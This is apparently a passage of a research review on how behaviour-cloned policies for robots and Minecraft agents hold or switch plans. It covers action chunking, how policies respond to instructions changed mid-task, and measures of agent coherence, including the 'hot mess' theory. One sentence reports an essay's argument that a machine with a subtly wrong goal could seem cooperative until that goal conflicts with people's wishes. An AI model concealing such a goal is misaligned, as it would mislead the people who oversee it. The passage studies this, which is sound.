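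PLATO changes which behaviour the plan summarises. Belkhale and Sadigh point out that a window of a second or two may end before the robot touches anything, so its "goal" is the same scene the window started with. Another window may contain the end of a push and the start of a lift, so the label for the push comes from the lift. PLATO uses contact sensors to find where each interaction with an object begins and ends. Its recogniser takes only the interaction as input, and its goal comes from after the interaction. The decoder receives the same plan while the robot reaches for the object and while it handles it. In another test, with about eight hours of play by one person in a two-dimensional world, average success over seven tasks was 40% with a goal only, 45% with Play-LMP and 71% with PLATO.

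*DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) collects results from CALVIN, a harder benchmark in which a robot receives up to five written instructions in a row and stops at its first failure. A goal-conditioned clone completed an average of 1.11 instructions, and a similar policy with latent plans completed 1.82. HULC, which picks its plans from a set of discrete codes, completed 2.64, or 2.24 without a separate controller that uses the gripper's camera.

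DreamFormer still trains a recogniser and a proposer. In a room absent from its training data, it completed an average of 1.30 instructions, compared with 0.67 for HULC. But GR-1, which first learned to predict video frames on a much larger dataset, completed 3.06. In unfamiliar scenes, training on a broad range of video has so far helped more than improving the plan.

### Taking the plan from a video

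*GROOT* applies the same idea to Minecraft, where some players chop a tree and others walk past it. An encoder reads a whole stretch of gameplay and outputs a code for what the player is doing, and a policy uses the code to predict the player's actions. The loss again combines cloning with a KL term, which compares the encoder's output with the output of a second network that receives only the earlier frames.

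The difference is that GROOT keeps its encoder when the agent acts. The user supplies a clip of someone doing the desired task, the encoder turns it into a code once, and the agent uses that code for the whole episode. No proposer draws a different plan a second later, so the agent follows the same plan for as long as the user wants.

The researchers tested GROOT on 30 tasks, such as collecting wood and building a snow golem from two blocks of snow and a carved pumpkin. Ten players compared pairs of videos using criteria written for each task. GROOT finished about 150 Elo points above the best earlier agent, which corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons, but far below experienced human players. Its lead was largest in building and using tools, where the order of steps matters. STEVE-1, which receives only a clip of the outcome, did better at crafting. The two agents also differed in their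 training, so GROOT's longer clips may not account for its whole lead.

*MimicPlay* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) learned plans from the movements of people's bare hands. A person played in a kitchen or at a desk for ten minutes while two cameras tracked one hand in three dimensions. A planner network learned to compress the current image and an image from 10 to 30 seconds later into a short plan, and to predict the hand's path from that plan. The researchers then froze the planner and trained a robot controller to follow its plans, using 20 or 40 demonstrations in which a person operated the robot.

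The table shows how often each method completed long kitchen tasks with at least three steps.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned cloning | 0% | 3% |
| Play-LMP | 7% | 13% |
| MimicPlay without human video | 23% | 40% |
| MimicPlay | 47% | 70% |

With 40 demonstrations, Play-LMP completed the first step less often than the better of two goal-conditioned clones (37% compared with 53%), but it completed the whole task slightly more often. We would expect this if plans help a policy continue a task it has started, but the difference in whole-task completion amounts to very few attempts. Most of Play-LMP's failures came at the first step, before it had much chance to abandon the task.

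MimicPlay follows a video of the whole task, which keeps the robot on course. At every step, it takes the next frame as its goal and computes a new plan instead of holding the old one. If the robot falls behind, the goals still advance, much as they did when a timer changed STEVE-1's goal from collecting dirt to building a tower.

### Plans that disappear and plans that are never drawn

The weight β must be neither too large nor too small. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured what happens at each extreme. They built simple navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations split equally among several routes around obstacles. The policy sees one picture at the start and outputs all 60 steps of its path at once, so it cannot switch routes halfway, and any failure comes from the plan or the decoder.

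The table shows how much information about the demonstrator's route was retained in z, and how often the policy reached a valid end without a collision.

| β | Two routes: information kept | Two routes: success | Four routes: information kept | Four routes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 76.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 96.5% | 91% | 93.8% |
| 0.02 | not tested | not tested | 62% | 72.8% |
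| 0.04 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.31 | 16% | 17.4% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.62 | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Success falls to zero because the decoder can no longer tell the routes apart. It outputs an average path, which runs into an obstacle.

The average KL term is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big) = I(A;Z\mid S) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big)$$

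The first part, I(A;Z | S), is how much information the plan carries about the person's actions beyond what the scene already shows. The second is the mismatch between the plans the recogniser produces overall and those the proposer draws. A plan that identifies one of K equally common routes must carry at least log K nats of information, which is 0.69 for two routes and 1.39 for four. The training loss therefore includes a penalty of at least β log K when the plan distinguishes the routes.

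Keeping them apart is worthwhile only if it reduces the cloning loss by more than β times the KL term. In the task with two routes, a plan that recorded the route lowered the cloning loss by 0.167, from 0.459 to 0.292, and had a KL term of 0.667. The reduction and the penalty are therefore equal when β is 0.167/0.667, or 0.25. This fits the table, where the policy did well at 0.1 and badly at 0.31. For four routes the same calculation gives about 0.03, and the plan recorded nothing about the route by 0.04.

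Reducing β leads to the opposite problem. With two routes and β at 0.001, the recogniser's plans identified the route perfectly, but success was 20 points lower than at 0.01, probably because the proposer drew plans that the decoder had never learned to use. Suppose the recogniser places every left-hand route near −3 and every right-hand route near +3, each with a width of 0.5. The proposer has only one bell curve, which fits best when centred on zero with a width of about 3. Roughly a quarter of its draws then fall between −1 and +1, where the decoder has had almost no training. A larger β would push the two groups together until they filled the gap.

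Datres and colleagues found the same problem with methods that only require the recogniser's plans to match the proposer's on average. With one such method, 72% of the recogniser's plans led to valid paths, but only 57% of the proposer's did. They also compared three proposers in Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block. When the decoder used the recogniser's plans, it reproduced demonstrations about equally well in all three cases. But the final overlap between the block and its target was almost zero with a proposer that ignored the scene, 0.44 with one that learned from it, and 0.75 when training also matched plans to the scenes they came from.

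They also tested a surgical robot that had to grasp a piece of bowel to the left or right of a sensitive area. The 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. A policy without a latent plan averaged the two and failed in all 20 trials. Another policy had a latent plan but collapsed onto one side during training, and it succeeded 85% of the time. A policy that has collapsed onto one side cannot switch to the other, so collapse can make a policy consistent even though it also makes it a poor copy of the demonstrators as a group.

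The right β depends on the task and how the programmer scales the losses. Lynch and colleagues found that any value below 1 kept their plans from disappearing, while Belkhale and Sadigh used values between 0.0001 and 0.001 and found their results very sensitive to the choice. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, a popular robot policy, uses 10 by default, and they think this probably erases its modes. That may do little harm on standard benchmarks. They estimated that the demonstrations in five of these contain 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation, which supports Pan and colleagues' finding that such data have few competing modes.

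### What a latent plan represents

The inferred "plan" need not be an intention, because recording any information lowers the loss if it improves the prediction of actions by more than the penalty for recording it. That information could be a goal, a route, a style, a demonstrator's clumsiness or a short movement of the wrist.

When training windows are short, the plan tends to record short movements rather than goals. Suppose β is 0.1, so recording which of two equally common goals a player has adds about 0.07 to the loss. Over one second on open ground, a player who wants wood and one who wants a cave press nearly the same keys, so knowing the goal might lower the prediction loss by only 0.02. Knowing whether the player is about to pass a tree on the left or the right might lower it by 0.3. The trained plan would then include the side of the tree and leave out the goal, even though the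 goal matters for the next ten minutes.

The recogniser's input also includes how the world responded to each action, so a plan can include facts that the demonstrator knew. In the example of the two roads home, the plan might record that the right-hand road was clear. If the proposer later draws this plan when that road is jammed, the policy will drive as though the road were clear for as long as the plan is held fixed.

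Lynch and colleagues mapped the plans for 512 windows of play and a set of labelled demonstrations. Plans involving the drawer lay in one region and plans involving buttons in another. This separation may partly reflect the arm's position, which differs between the two tasks and is part of the recogniser's input. Belkhale and Sadigh drew similar maps for Play-LMP and PLATO. Different tasks overlapped in Play-LMP's map and formed clearer groups in PLATO's, though pushing and pulling still overlapped there, apparently because the movements are alike.

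They also found that the proposer can depend on irrelevant details. PLATO's proposer normally sees only the objects. When they let it see the robot's starting position as well, success at lifting a block in the two-dimensional world fell from 72% to 50%, and success at turning one on its side fell from 74% to 44%. They think the proposer had begun to choose plans based on the robot's position rather than on what was to happen to the block.

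An experiment could show what a plan means, which can't be determined from a map. The experimenter would take the plan from a recording in which a Minecraft player turns right towards a tree and cuts wood, hold it fixed, and start the policy in a new place with a tree on the left and a cave on the right.

| What the plan encodes | What the policy should do |
|---|---|
| The goal of getting wood | Turn left and cut the tree |
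| The movement | Turn right, towards the cave |
| The player's style | Move in the same manner, towards either one |
| Nothing that the policy uses | Act as it would with any other plan |

The experiment also needs a condition with the same scene but a plan from someone looking for a cave. Otherwise a policy that always cuts the nearest tree would appear to have the goal of getting wood.

GROOT's evaluation comes closest to this. All its reference clips came from a different type of landscape from the one the agent acted in, and its code stayed fixed throughout. The agent still built snow golems and collected wood, so the code can't simply be a list of movements to repeat. But the test did not put the objects of two goals in conflict, and each attempt lasted only 600 frames, or half a minute. It shows that a fixed code can guide a short task in a different landscape, but not whether it could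 keep the agent intent on building a house while it spends ten minutes fetching sand.

How long a policy should hold a plan depends on what the plan contains. A policy could usefully keep a plan to get wood until it had enough, but if the plan is to turn left, holding it for a minute would make the player walk in circles.

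## Committing when acting, and what commitment costs

A policy can also keep to one course without a latent plan if the program that runs it queries it less often. The usual method is *action chunking*, which the robot policies that Lian and colleagues tested already use. From one observation, the policy predicts a chunk of l actions, and the program executes the first h before querying the policy again. The policy can change course at every step if h is 1, but if h equals l, it can't react to new observations until the whole chunk has been executed. Some popular robot policies execute eight actions at a time, and others execute 50 or more.

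Because the policy draws the whole chunk at once, all its actions can come from the same mode. In the earlier Minecraft example, which had two equally common goals, ten actions drawn separately had a 1 in 512 chance of all serving the same goal. If the policy draws them as two chunks of five, the chance is 1 in 2.

But the policy can still change goals each time it draws a new chunk. Suppose nothing on the screen favours either goal. Over a minute of play, or 1,200 actions, a memoryless policy that drew every action separately would change goals about 600 times. With chunks of ten actions, it would still change goals about 60 times.

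### What a longer chunk gains and loses

Liu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues (2024) set out in *Bidirectional Decoding* to explain why some researchers found long chunks essential and others found them harmful. The last action in a chunk depends on the earlier ones, so a chunk gives the policy a short memory of its own actions. But by that last action, the policy's latest observation is h steps old.

They compare two policies that receive equally many observations, one executing h actions per chunk and the other executing more. Let Δ be the expected error of the policy with the longer chunk minus that of the other. In simplified notation, they prove that

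$$\alpha_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{old}}\,(1-q_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{new}}\,(1-q_{\text{new}}) - \alpha_{\text{old}}$$

Here α_new is what the policy with the shorter chunk gains from recent states that the longer-chunk policy misses, and α_old is what the longer-chunk policy gains from older states. Each ε is the most a policy can lose by guessing the missing states wrongly, and each q measures how reliably a policy can infer those states.

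In a predictable environment, a policy can infer the recent states from its own actions, so q_new is one, the right-hand side is negative, and the longer chunk performs better. In an unpredictable environment, recent observations contain a lot that the policy could not have inferred, so α_new is large. If the older states also matter little, the left-hand side is positive and the shorter chunk performs better.

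A small simulation shows both effects. A demonstrator walks along a line of 11 positions and pauses for several steps in the middle. The policy receives only its current position, which doesn't indicate how long it has paused. With no randomness, a policy that executed ten actions at a time reproduced the demonstrator's pauses exactly. The best number of actions to execute at a time was five when 20% of forward moves failed at random, and one when 40% failed.

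### Choosing the draw that fits the last plan

Liu and colleagues' method, Bidirectional Decoding, tries to keep the consistency of a long chunk while reacting at every step. The program draws 16 candidate chunks, chooses one, executes only its first action, and then starts again with a new observation. Its first criterion for choosing is how far a candidate departs from the chunk chosen one step earlier:

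$$L_B = \sum_{\tau=0}^{l-1} \rho^{\tau}\left\lVert a^{(t)}_{t+\tau} - \hat a^{(t-1)}_{t+\tau}\right\rVert_2$$

The bracketed superscript is the time of the prediction, and ρ sets the weight of later actions. This criterion is close to the measure of conflict that Lian and colleagues used to evaluate robot policies, but the program uses it to choose actions. The second criterion favours candidates that resemble other draws from the policy and differ from those of an earlier, half-trained version. It is meant to reject poor plans, including an old plan that new observations have made obsolete.

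The method relies on at least one of the 16 candidates continuing the current course. If each candidate has a 50% chance of continuing it, the chance that none does is 1 in 65,536. If each has a 5% chance, the chance that none does is 44%. The method should therefore stay on a common route much more reliably than on a rare one.

On seven simulated tasks, Bidirectional Decoding raised success by 32% relative to drawing a fresh chunk at every step. Adding a simpler method that averages the new chunk with the previous one raised the gain to 46%. Averaging alone worsened performance on two of the tasks, perhaps because it sometimes blended a left-hand plan with a right-hand one.

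Liu and colleagues also added random disturbances to the robot's movements in Push-T. The table gives success rates in percent.

| How the program used the policy | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute chunks, ordinary draws | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Execute chunks, Bidirectional Decoding | 66.1 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| New chunk every step, ordinary draws | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
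| New chunk every step, Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Without noise, drawing a new chunk at every step lowered the score by about 15 points, and Bidirectional Decoding recovered about a third of that loss. With noise, Bidirectional Decoding gave the best results of the four methods. It also roughly doubled the computing time per decision. When a real robot had to grasp a cup that someone was pulling along on a string, Bidirectional Decoding succeeded at least twice as often as the alternatives.

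These are success rates and don't measure how often a policy switched goals. Pan and colleagues found no competing modes in Push-T, so the gains on that task may come from filtering out poor samples.

*WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps successive plans similar by changing where each draw begins. It starts from either the last chunk or the policy's earlier forecast of the chunk it now needs, with some noise added, whereas generative policies usually start from pure noise. In a toy example, half the demonstrations pass above two obstacles and half pass below. An ordinary policy that draws afresh at each step switches between the two routes, while WarmPrior stays with one. Adding less noise makes WarmPrior steadier but preserves less variety.

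The difference was largest without chunks. On one hard task, an ordinary policy's success rate fell from 23.3% to 1.3% when it executed one action at a time instead of eight. Across the tasks Kang and colleagues tested this way, WarmPrior recovered most of the loss. But they attribute part of its overall benefit to an effect unrelated to switching. A draw that starts near a sensible action has a shorter, straighter path to its result, which makes the network's job easier.

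### Chunks that help for other reasons

Researchers often say that chunks help because they make behaviour consistent. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this explanation by removing the consistency but keeping the old observations. Their *delayed policy* draws each action separately, based on what the robot's camera showed several steps earlier.

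They trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The delayed policy matched or outperformed action chunking. They got the same result with a version of π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, trained on Libero tasks. So consistency within a chunk did not explain action chunking's performance on these benchmarks.

Old observations helped partly because people do not react instantly. The image from ten steps earlier predicted a demonstrator's action best, and the current image predicted it worse than almost any image from the previous 18 steps. Using old observations also reduced the build-up of small errors.

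On other tasks, delay alone could not explain the whole benefit. Lazzati and colleagues propose that a network that predicts 20 actions from one image in effect learns 20 policies, each with a different delay. Averaging several imperfect policies often works better than using any one of them, and switching among them may help similarly. When they ran a chunking policy with a randomly chosen delay at each step, it matched ordinary chunking in every setting they tried, including on real robots.

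However, Lazzati and colleagues report that their policies had no significant multimodality. A policy with only one course of action can't switch to another, however often it samples. At a fork with two equally common routes, a delayed policy would waver just as a memoryless one does, because an old image of the fork is no more informative than a new one. The experiment shows that success with chunks is not evidence of competing modes, but it does not test whether chunks prevent switching where such modes exist.

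### Drawing a route once

A chunk ends after a fixed number of steps, even if the policy could still switch to another path. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) instead trains a policy to recognise where demonstrators' paths divide, sample one path there, and keep to it for the rest of the episode. A program first sorts the demonstrators' hand movements into up to 32 clusters, which serve as modes. One network learns where the paths divide and how likely each mode is at that point. A second network, which chooses the actions, receives the sampled mode as an extra input.

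The policy should draw a mode only if the choice is really open, and this was hard to get right. Version 4 committed if the uncertainty about the mode, H, was at least half of its largest possible value, ln M, where M is the number of clusters. When the demonstrations started from more varied positions, the clustering program divided the same two routes into about 30 clusters. An even choice between two clusters has an uncertainty of ln 2, which is only 20% of ln 30, so the policy treated the choice as settled. Version 5 commits whenever the uncertainty is at least that of an even choice between two options:

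$$\frac{H}{\ln M} \ge \min\left(\tfrac12,\ \frac{\ln 2}{\ln M}\right)$$

Yang measured the effect on a simple two-dimensional task with two routes around an obstacle. With the most varied starting positions, version 4 committed in 22% of episodes and version 5 in 81%. Route switches fell from 1.38 to 0.35 per episode when the policy chose again at every step, and success rose from 74.4% to 91.2%. This is direct evidence, which most research on chunks lacks, that holding a choice reduces switching. However, Yang designed the change using the same task.

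One test uses a simulated kitchen task that played no part in the design. Demonstrators did four chores in 35 different orders, and the robot had to complete four. The table compares different ways of running networks with the same training. It also includes BeT, the strongest of the eight alternatives Yang tried.

| Policy | Episodes with all four chores completed |
|---|---|
| No mode drawn | 24.8% |
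| Mode drawn, then redrawn whenever the arm seemed to stall | 23.0% |
| Mode redrawn after each chore | 42.7% |
| Mode drawn once and kept (version 5) | 45.2% |
| BeT, which chooses afresh for every chunk | 29.3% |

Drawing a mode helped only if the policy kept it long enough. The rule for stalls redrew the mode about four times per episode, because the arm often moves very little during kitchen work, which the program wrongly classified as a stall. Redrawing after each chore did almost no harm, presumably because it didn't interrupt a chore partway through.

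A policy can complete the kitchen chores without such a mechanism. A published diffusion policy, which used a different network, much longer training and another way of specifying movements, completed all four chores in all 50 episodes on Yang's installation. Holding a mode improved a comparatively weak policy but may add little to a strong one.

Holding a mode also did not help when the chosen route was impassable. Yang blocked the route in the two-dimensional task with a wall that had not appeared in training. Success fell to between 33% and 48% for all the policies that draw their actions at random, including ElevateHead, so the drop was not specific to policies that hold a mode. But getting past the wall requires a new decision, which a policy built to keep its first decision cannot make.

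### How fast the world changes

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied when an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and thinking took time that it could have spent moving. Bold agents finished their current plan before thinking again, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

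The best degree of commitment depended on how fast the world changed relative to how fast the agent could act. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rechecking plans that were still good. They did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept walking towards holes that had already disappeared.

Reconsidering takes a cloned policy only a fraction of a second, so lost time matters less. The larger problem is that the policy may switch goals. A person who reconsiders compares the options and usually reaches the same answer, but a memoryless policy with two equally likely options chooses at random each time.

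The trade-off is similar all the same. Suppose a policy at such a fork redraws its route every h steps, and half the redraws change the route, each wasting s steps. Redrawing then wastes s/(2h) steps per step taken. Suppose also that with probability q at each step, something happens that makes the current route useless. On average, the policy finds out about h/2 steps later, which wastes another qh/2 steps per step taken. The total is smallest when

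$$h = \sqrt{s/q}$$

If a change of route wastes four steps and the world changes once every 100 steps, the policy should redraw every 20 steps. If the world changes four times as often, it should redraw every ten. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' simulation, in which the best chunk became shorter as noise increased.

Redrawing the goal at fixed intervals is crude because the timing doesn't depend on what has happened. Bratman's planner reconsiders when there is a reason to. For a robot, such reasons include finishing a chore, reaching a wall and receiving a new instruction from its user.

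### New instructions halfway through a task

Robot policies that follow written instructions usually learn from recordings in which the instruction never changes. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how these policies behave when it changes.

In *SwitchVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interrupted simulated robots with a new task before they touched an object, while they were touching it, or after the main action. They compared their method with two vision-language-action models, π0 (an earlier relative of π0.5) and OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives success rates in percent.

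| New instruction | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | SwitchVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 98.0 | 93.0 |
| Before contact | 40.7 | 40.6 | 93.5 |
| During contact | 8.3 | 11.1 | 50.9 |
| After the main action | 10.2 | 13.0 | 68.7 |

A robot already holding something had to put it back properly before starting the new task, and dropping it counted as a failure. This rule probably lowered the scores for later interruptions, but it can't have caused the failures before contact.

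Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, found failures that began even earlier. In a simulated kitchen with two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet, the user asked for one bowl and then changed to the other. π0 and π0.5 followed the change in all 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only two of 80 when it came 15 steps later, even though the gripper typically didn't close on a bowl until 37 to 51 steps had passed. For changes between step 12 and step 42, π0.5 fetched the new bowl 1.2% of the time, carried on with the old task 71.9% of the time, and got stuck in the remaining cases.

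*DERAIL* (2026) calls this tendency *trajectory hijacking*. The study tested five policies on two sets of simulated tasks, and performance generally fell as the new instruction came later. In one experiment, a policy trained on the instruction "remain still" often failed to stop when it received that instruction partway through a task, especially when its gripper was already close to an object.

An unfinished chunk can delay a robot's response, but it was not the main cause of these failures. *DERAIL* discarded leftover actions and cleared the policy's stored context whenever the instruction changed. Li, Liu and colleagues left at most four actions in the queue. When they discarded those too, success stayed at 5% or below.

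### Why training permits deafness

Li, Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary demonstrations cannot penalise a policy for ignoring its instructions once the task is under way. Let x be the robot's situation, including its recent movements, and let ℓ be the instruction. Early in a recording, the same x may occur with several instructions. Once the arm is heading for the stove, every recording with that x has the same instruction, which we can call g(x). Now take any policy π and make a deaf version of it for these situations:

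$$\tilde\pi(a \mid x, \ell) = \pi(a \mid x, g(x))$$

The deaf version ignores the real instruction and uses the one that the situation implies. In the training data, these two are always the same. Both policies therefore make identical predictions on every training example and get exactly the same loss:

$$J(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi)$$

They differ only when a user gives an instruction that doesn't match the situation, which never happens in the data. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would contain no such mismatch either.

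The proof shows that training allows a network to ignore instructions, but not that training causes this, since a network could still learn to follow the instruction everywhere. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that networks tend to rely on the simplest sufficient cue, and their measurements support this. Ten steps into the bowl task, a simple classifier given only image features could identify the robot's target bowl at least 96% of the time. The robots also began to ignore new instructions at that point.

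They also found that a new instruction caused 93% of the necessary change in π0.5's movement at the start but only 1% at step 20, even though the part of the network that chooses actions still gave the instruction at least 92% of its original weight in the calculation.

In another set of tasks, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 requests for a different object at step 20. But it followed every request that kept the object and changed its destination, up to step 40. The motion of an arm reaching for a bowl shows which object is the target but not where the bowl will go, so the policy had to learn to use the destination given in the instruction.

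### Steady and hard to redirect

Once a robot arm has moved towards the stove, its camera shows the stove bowl up close, and this view keeps the arm going there. Similarly, a first step probably settled the choice between two villagers for the agent that Jucys and colleagues studied. The policy doesn't waver because its situation determines its next action, but this also makes the instruction redundant, so a new instruction may have no effect.

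Memory can add to the problem. In the earlier example with actions *a* and *b*, three *a*'s in a row raised the odds of goal 1 to 64 to 1. Suppose the policy learned from captions that only roughly indicated what players wanted, so that a caption naming goal 2 multiplies the odds of goal 2 by ten. A request for goal 2 then makes that goal 91% likely at the start of an episode, but only 14% likely after three *a*'s. A perfect predictor of the captioned recordings would behave this way, since a player who has just chosen *a* three times probably does want goal 1, even when the caption names goal 2.

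Methods that impose consistency during execution can make the problem worse. If 80% of a policy's draws follow a new instruction, a single draw will usually switch to the new task. But if the policy draws 16 candidate chunks, there is a 97% chance that at least one continues the old task, and a program that chooses the candidate closest to its last plan will nearly always choose the old task. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind favour continuing the current motion by design. Erasing the stored plan whenever the instruction changes would remove this effect, but would not help a policy that has learned to ignore the instruction.

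One remedy for such a policy is to exaggerate whatever response remains. The method in *DERAIL* asks the policy what it would do under the new instruction and under an instruction for a task that is pulling it off course, often the old one. It then pushes the action away from the second answer:

$$a = a_{\text{new}} + w\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

This resembles the guidance that made STEVE-1 follow its goals. The full method adjusts the weight w according to how close the robot is to the paths of competing tasks. In one set of simulated tasks with a mid-task change, it raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%. When the change came even later, the rate rose only from 0.8% to 14.2%. A real robot arm running π0 picked up the newly requested block in 52 of 80 trials with the method and 22 of 80 without it.

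Exaggeration can't help if the two answers are the same. In the bowl task, Li, Liu and colleagues tried a similar method, and it worked in eight or nine of 20 trials at step 12 but in at most one of 20 at each later step. Moving the robot worked much better. Their program moves the arm to a position from which successful robots had approached the new bowl, then returns control to the policy. The situation there indicates the new task, and success rose from 1.2% to 93.1%. Simply returning the arm to its starting position and beginning again worked 90% of the time. Both methods are easier in a simulation than in a crowded room, and both make the robot drop anything it is holding.

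Training on data that includes changes of instruction addresses the cause. Li, Liu and colleagues generated about 600 simulated episodes, most with a change partway through, and trained π0.5 on them with ordinary behavior cloning. The trained policy followed 87.5% of mid-task changes. A similar procedure with π0 reached only 62.5%.

SwitchVLA creates such examples from ordinary recordings. During training, it takes a moment when the robot is holding an object, pairs it with an instruction for another task, and treats the recorded movement played backwards as the correct response. If the robot isn't touching anything, the correct response is to move towards the usual starting position for the new task. STEVE-1's packed sequences, in which the goal changes partway through, have a similar effect.

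Keeping the choice as an explicit input, as ElevateHead does, seems to make behavior steadier and let a user control it by changing the input. In the kitchen, when Yang set the mode by hand, the robot began with the expected chore in 95% of successful episodes. But a mode, like an instruction, can become redundant. When the starting position in the two-dimensional task already determined the demonstrators' route, runs with the same mode setting took the same route only 58% of the time. The policy had learned to choose the route from the starting position, so changing the mode had little effect.

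## Whether incoherent agents are harder to predict

An observer who knows that a Minecraft player wants a house can predict that she will gather wood, even without knowing which tree she will cut first. The prediction fails if she gives up the house for a cave halfway through. Whether incoherent agents are generally harder to predict than coherent ones may depend on what "coherent" means. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and an agent can be coherent in one sense and incoherent in another.

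### Four senses of coherence

| Sense | What a coherent agent does | Example of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Keeps one goal within an episode | A player leaves a half-built house to explore a cave |
| Repeatability | Reaches the same outcome when rerun from the same start | A robot fetches the left bowl in one run and the right bowl in the next |
| Consistent preferences | Has preferences that do not defeat one another | Someone pays to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea |
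| Fit to a goal | Behaves in a way that some goal describes well | A machine turns right whenever it meets a wall, wherever that takes it |

Switching and dithering are failures of persistence, which is different from repeatability. The Minecraft agent that Jucys and colleagues placed between two villagers usually kept to one villager within a run, but not to the same one in every run. Having a coherent goal doesn't make an agent predictable either. A skilled player of rock-paper-scissors has one goal and consistent preferences, but chooses each move at random so that nobody can predict it. Predictable behavior can also come from a malfunction, as when a broken robot drives into the same wall every time.

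Theorems about rational choice address the third sense, and they matter more for safety than for prediction. The other three senses affect prediction directly.

### Predicting moves from a goal

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) expresses the fourth sense as a calculation. It compares two ways of predicting how a triangle moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A *device* description gives the probability of each move based on the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. An *agent* description specifies a balloon and predicts that the triangle will take the shortest route to it, apart from occasional wrong moves.

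The calculation averages over all the rules to get M_d, the probability of the observed moves τ if the triangle is a device. It averages over all the goals to get M_g, the probability if the triangle is an agent. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau) + M_d(\tau)}$$

The table gives a score for each description, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed moves under that description. A lower score means better prediction, and each extra point means the observed moves are 2.7 times less probable.

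| Behaviour | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The fourth row shows how a change of goal affects prediction. If the observer assumes a fixed goal, the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t+1), so that changes become less likely over time, the odds favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. An observer who expects occasional changes can therefore still predict most of the moves from goals.

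Each goal switch lengthens the description of an agent's behavior, so frequent switches make the agent harder to predict. A switch at step 20 adds about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats. A goal that singles out one best move saves at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, per step compared with guessing among the four directions. The new goal must therefore last at least four steps to offset the switch. If an agent changes goals every two or three steps, an observer does no better by tracking its goals than by guessing. For the random walk in the last row, both descriptions were longer than the 138.6 nats that guessing would have needed.

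A memoryless policy chooses its next action using only its current observation, so someone who has the network can calculate the exact probability of each next action, however often the policy has switched goals in the past. But most observers don't have the network, and even those who do may want to know where the policy will end up many steps later.

### The hot mess survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in an essay that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume instead that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal relentlessly.

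To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them together listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence without knowing the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

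The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. This may be because the question combined three senses of the word: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how self-consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself.

Sohl-Dickstein also points out that people may rate intelligent entities as less coherent because their plans are harder to understand. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we can explain fewer of the crow's actions. If so, the raters judged crows incoherent because they found them hard to predict, and we can't use the survey to determine whether incoherence makes anything less predictable.

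The essay also claims that incoherence is less likely to come as a surprise. A machine with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with what people want, whereas an incoherent machine would show its faults throughout its development. This is plausible as a claim about whether a machine will fail, but it doesn't help much in predicting when or how. If a robot drops one plate in ten, its owner can be sure it will drop more but can't predict which ones.

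### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They ran AI models many times on the same task and split the average error into two parts. For a numerical answer f and a correct answer y, the split is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(y-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

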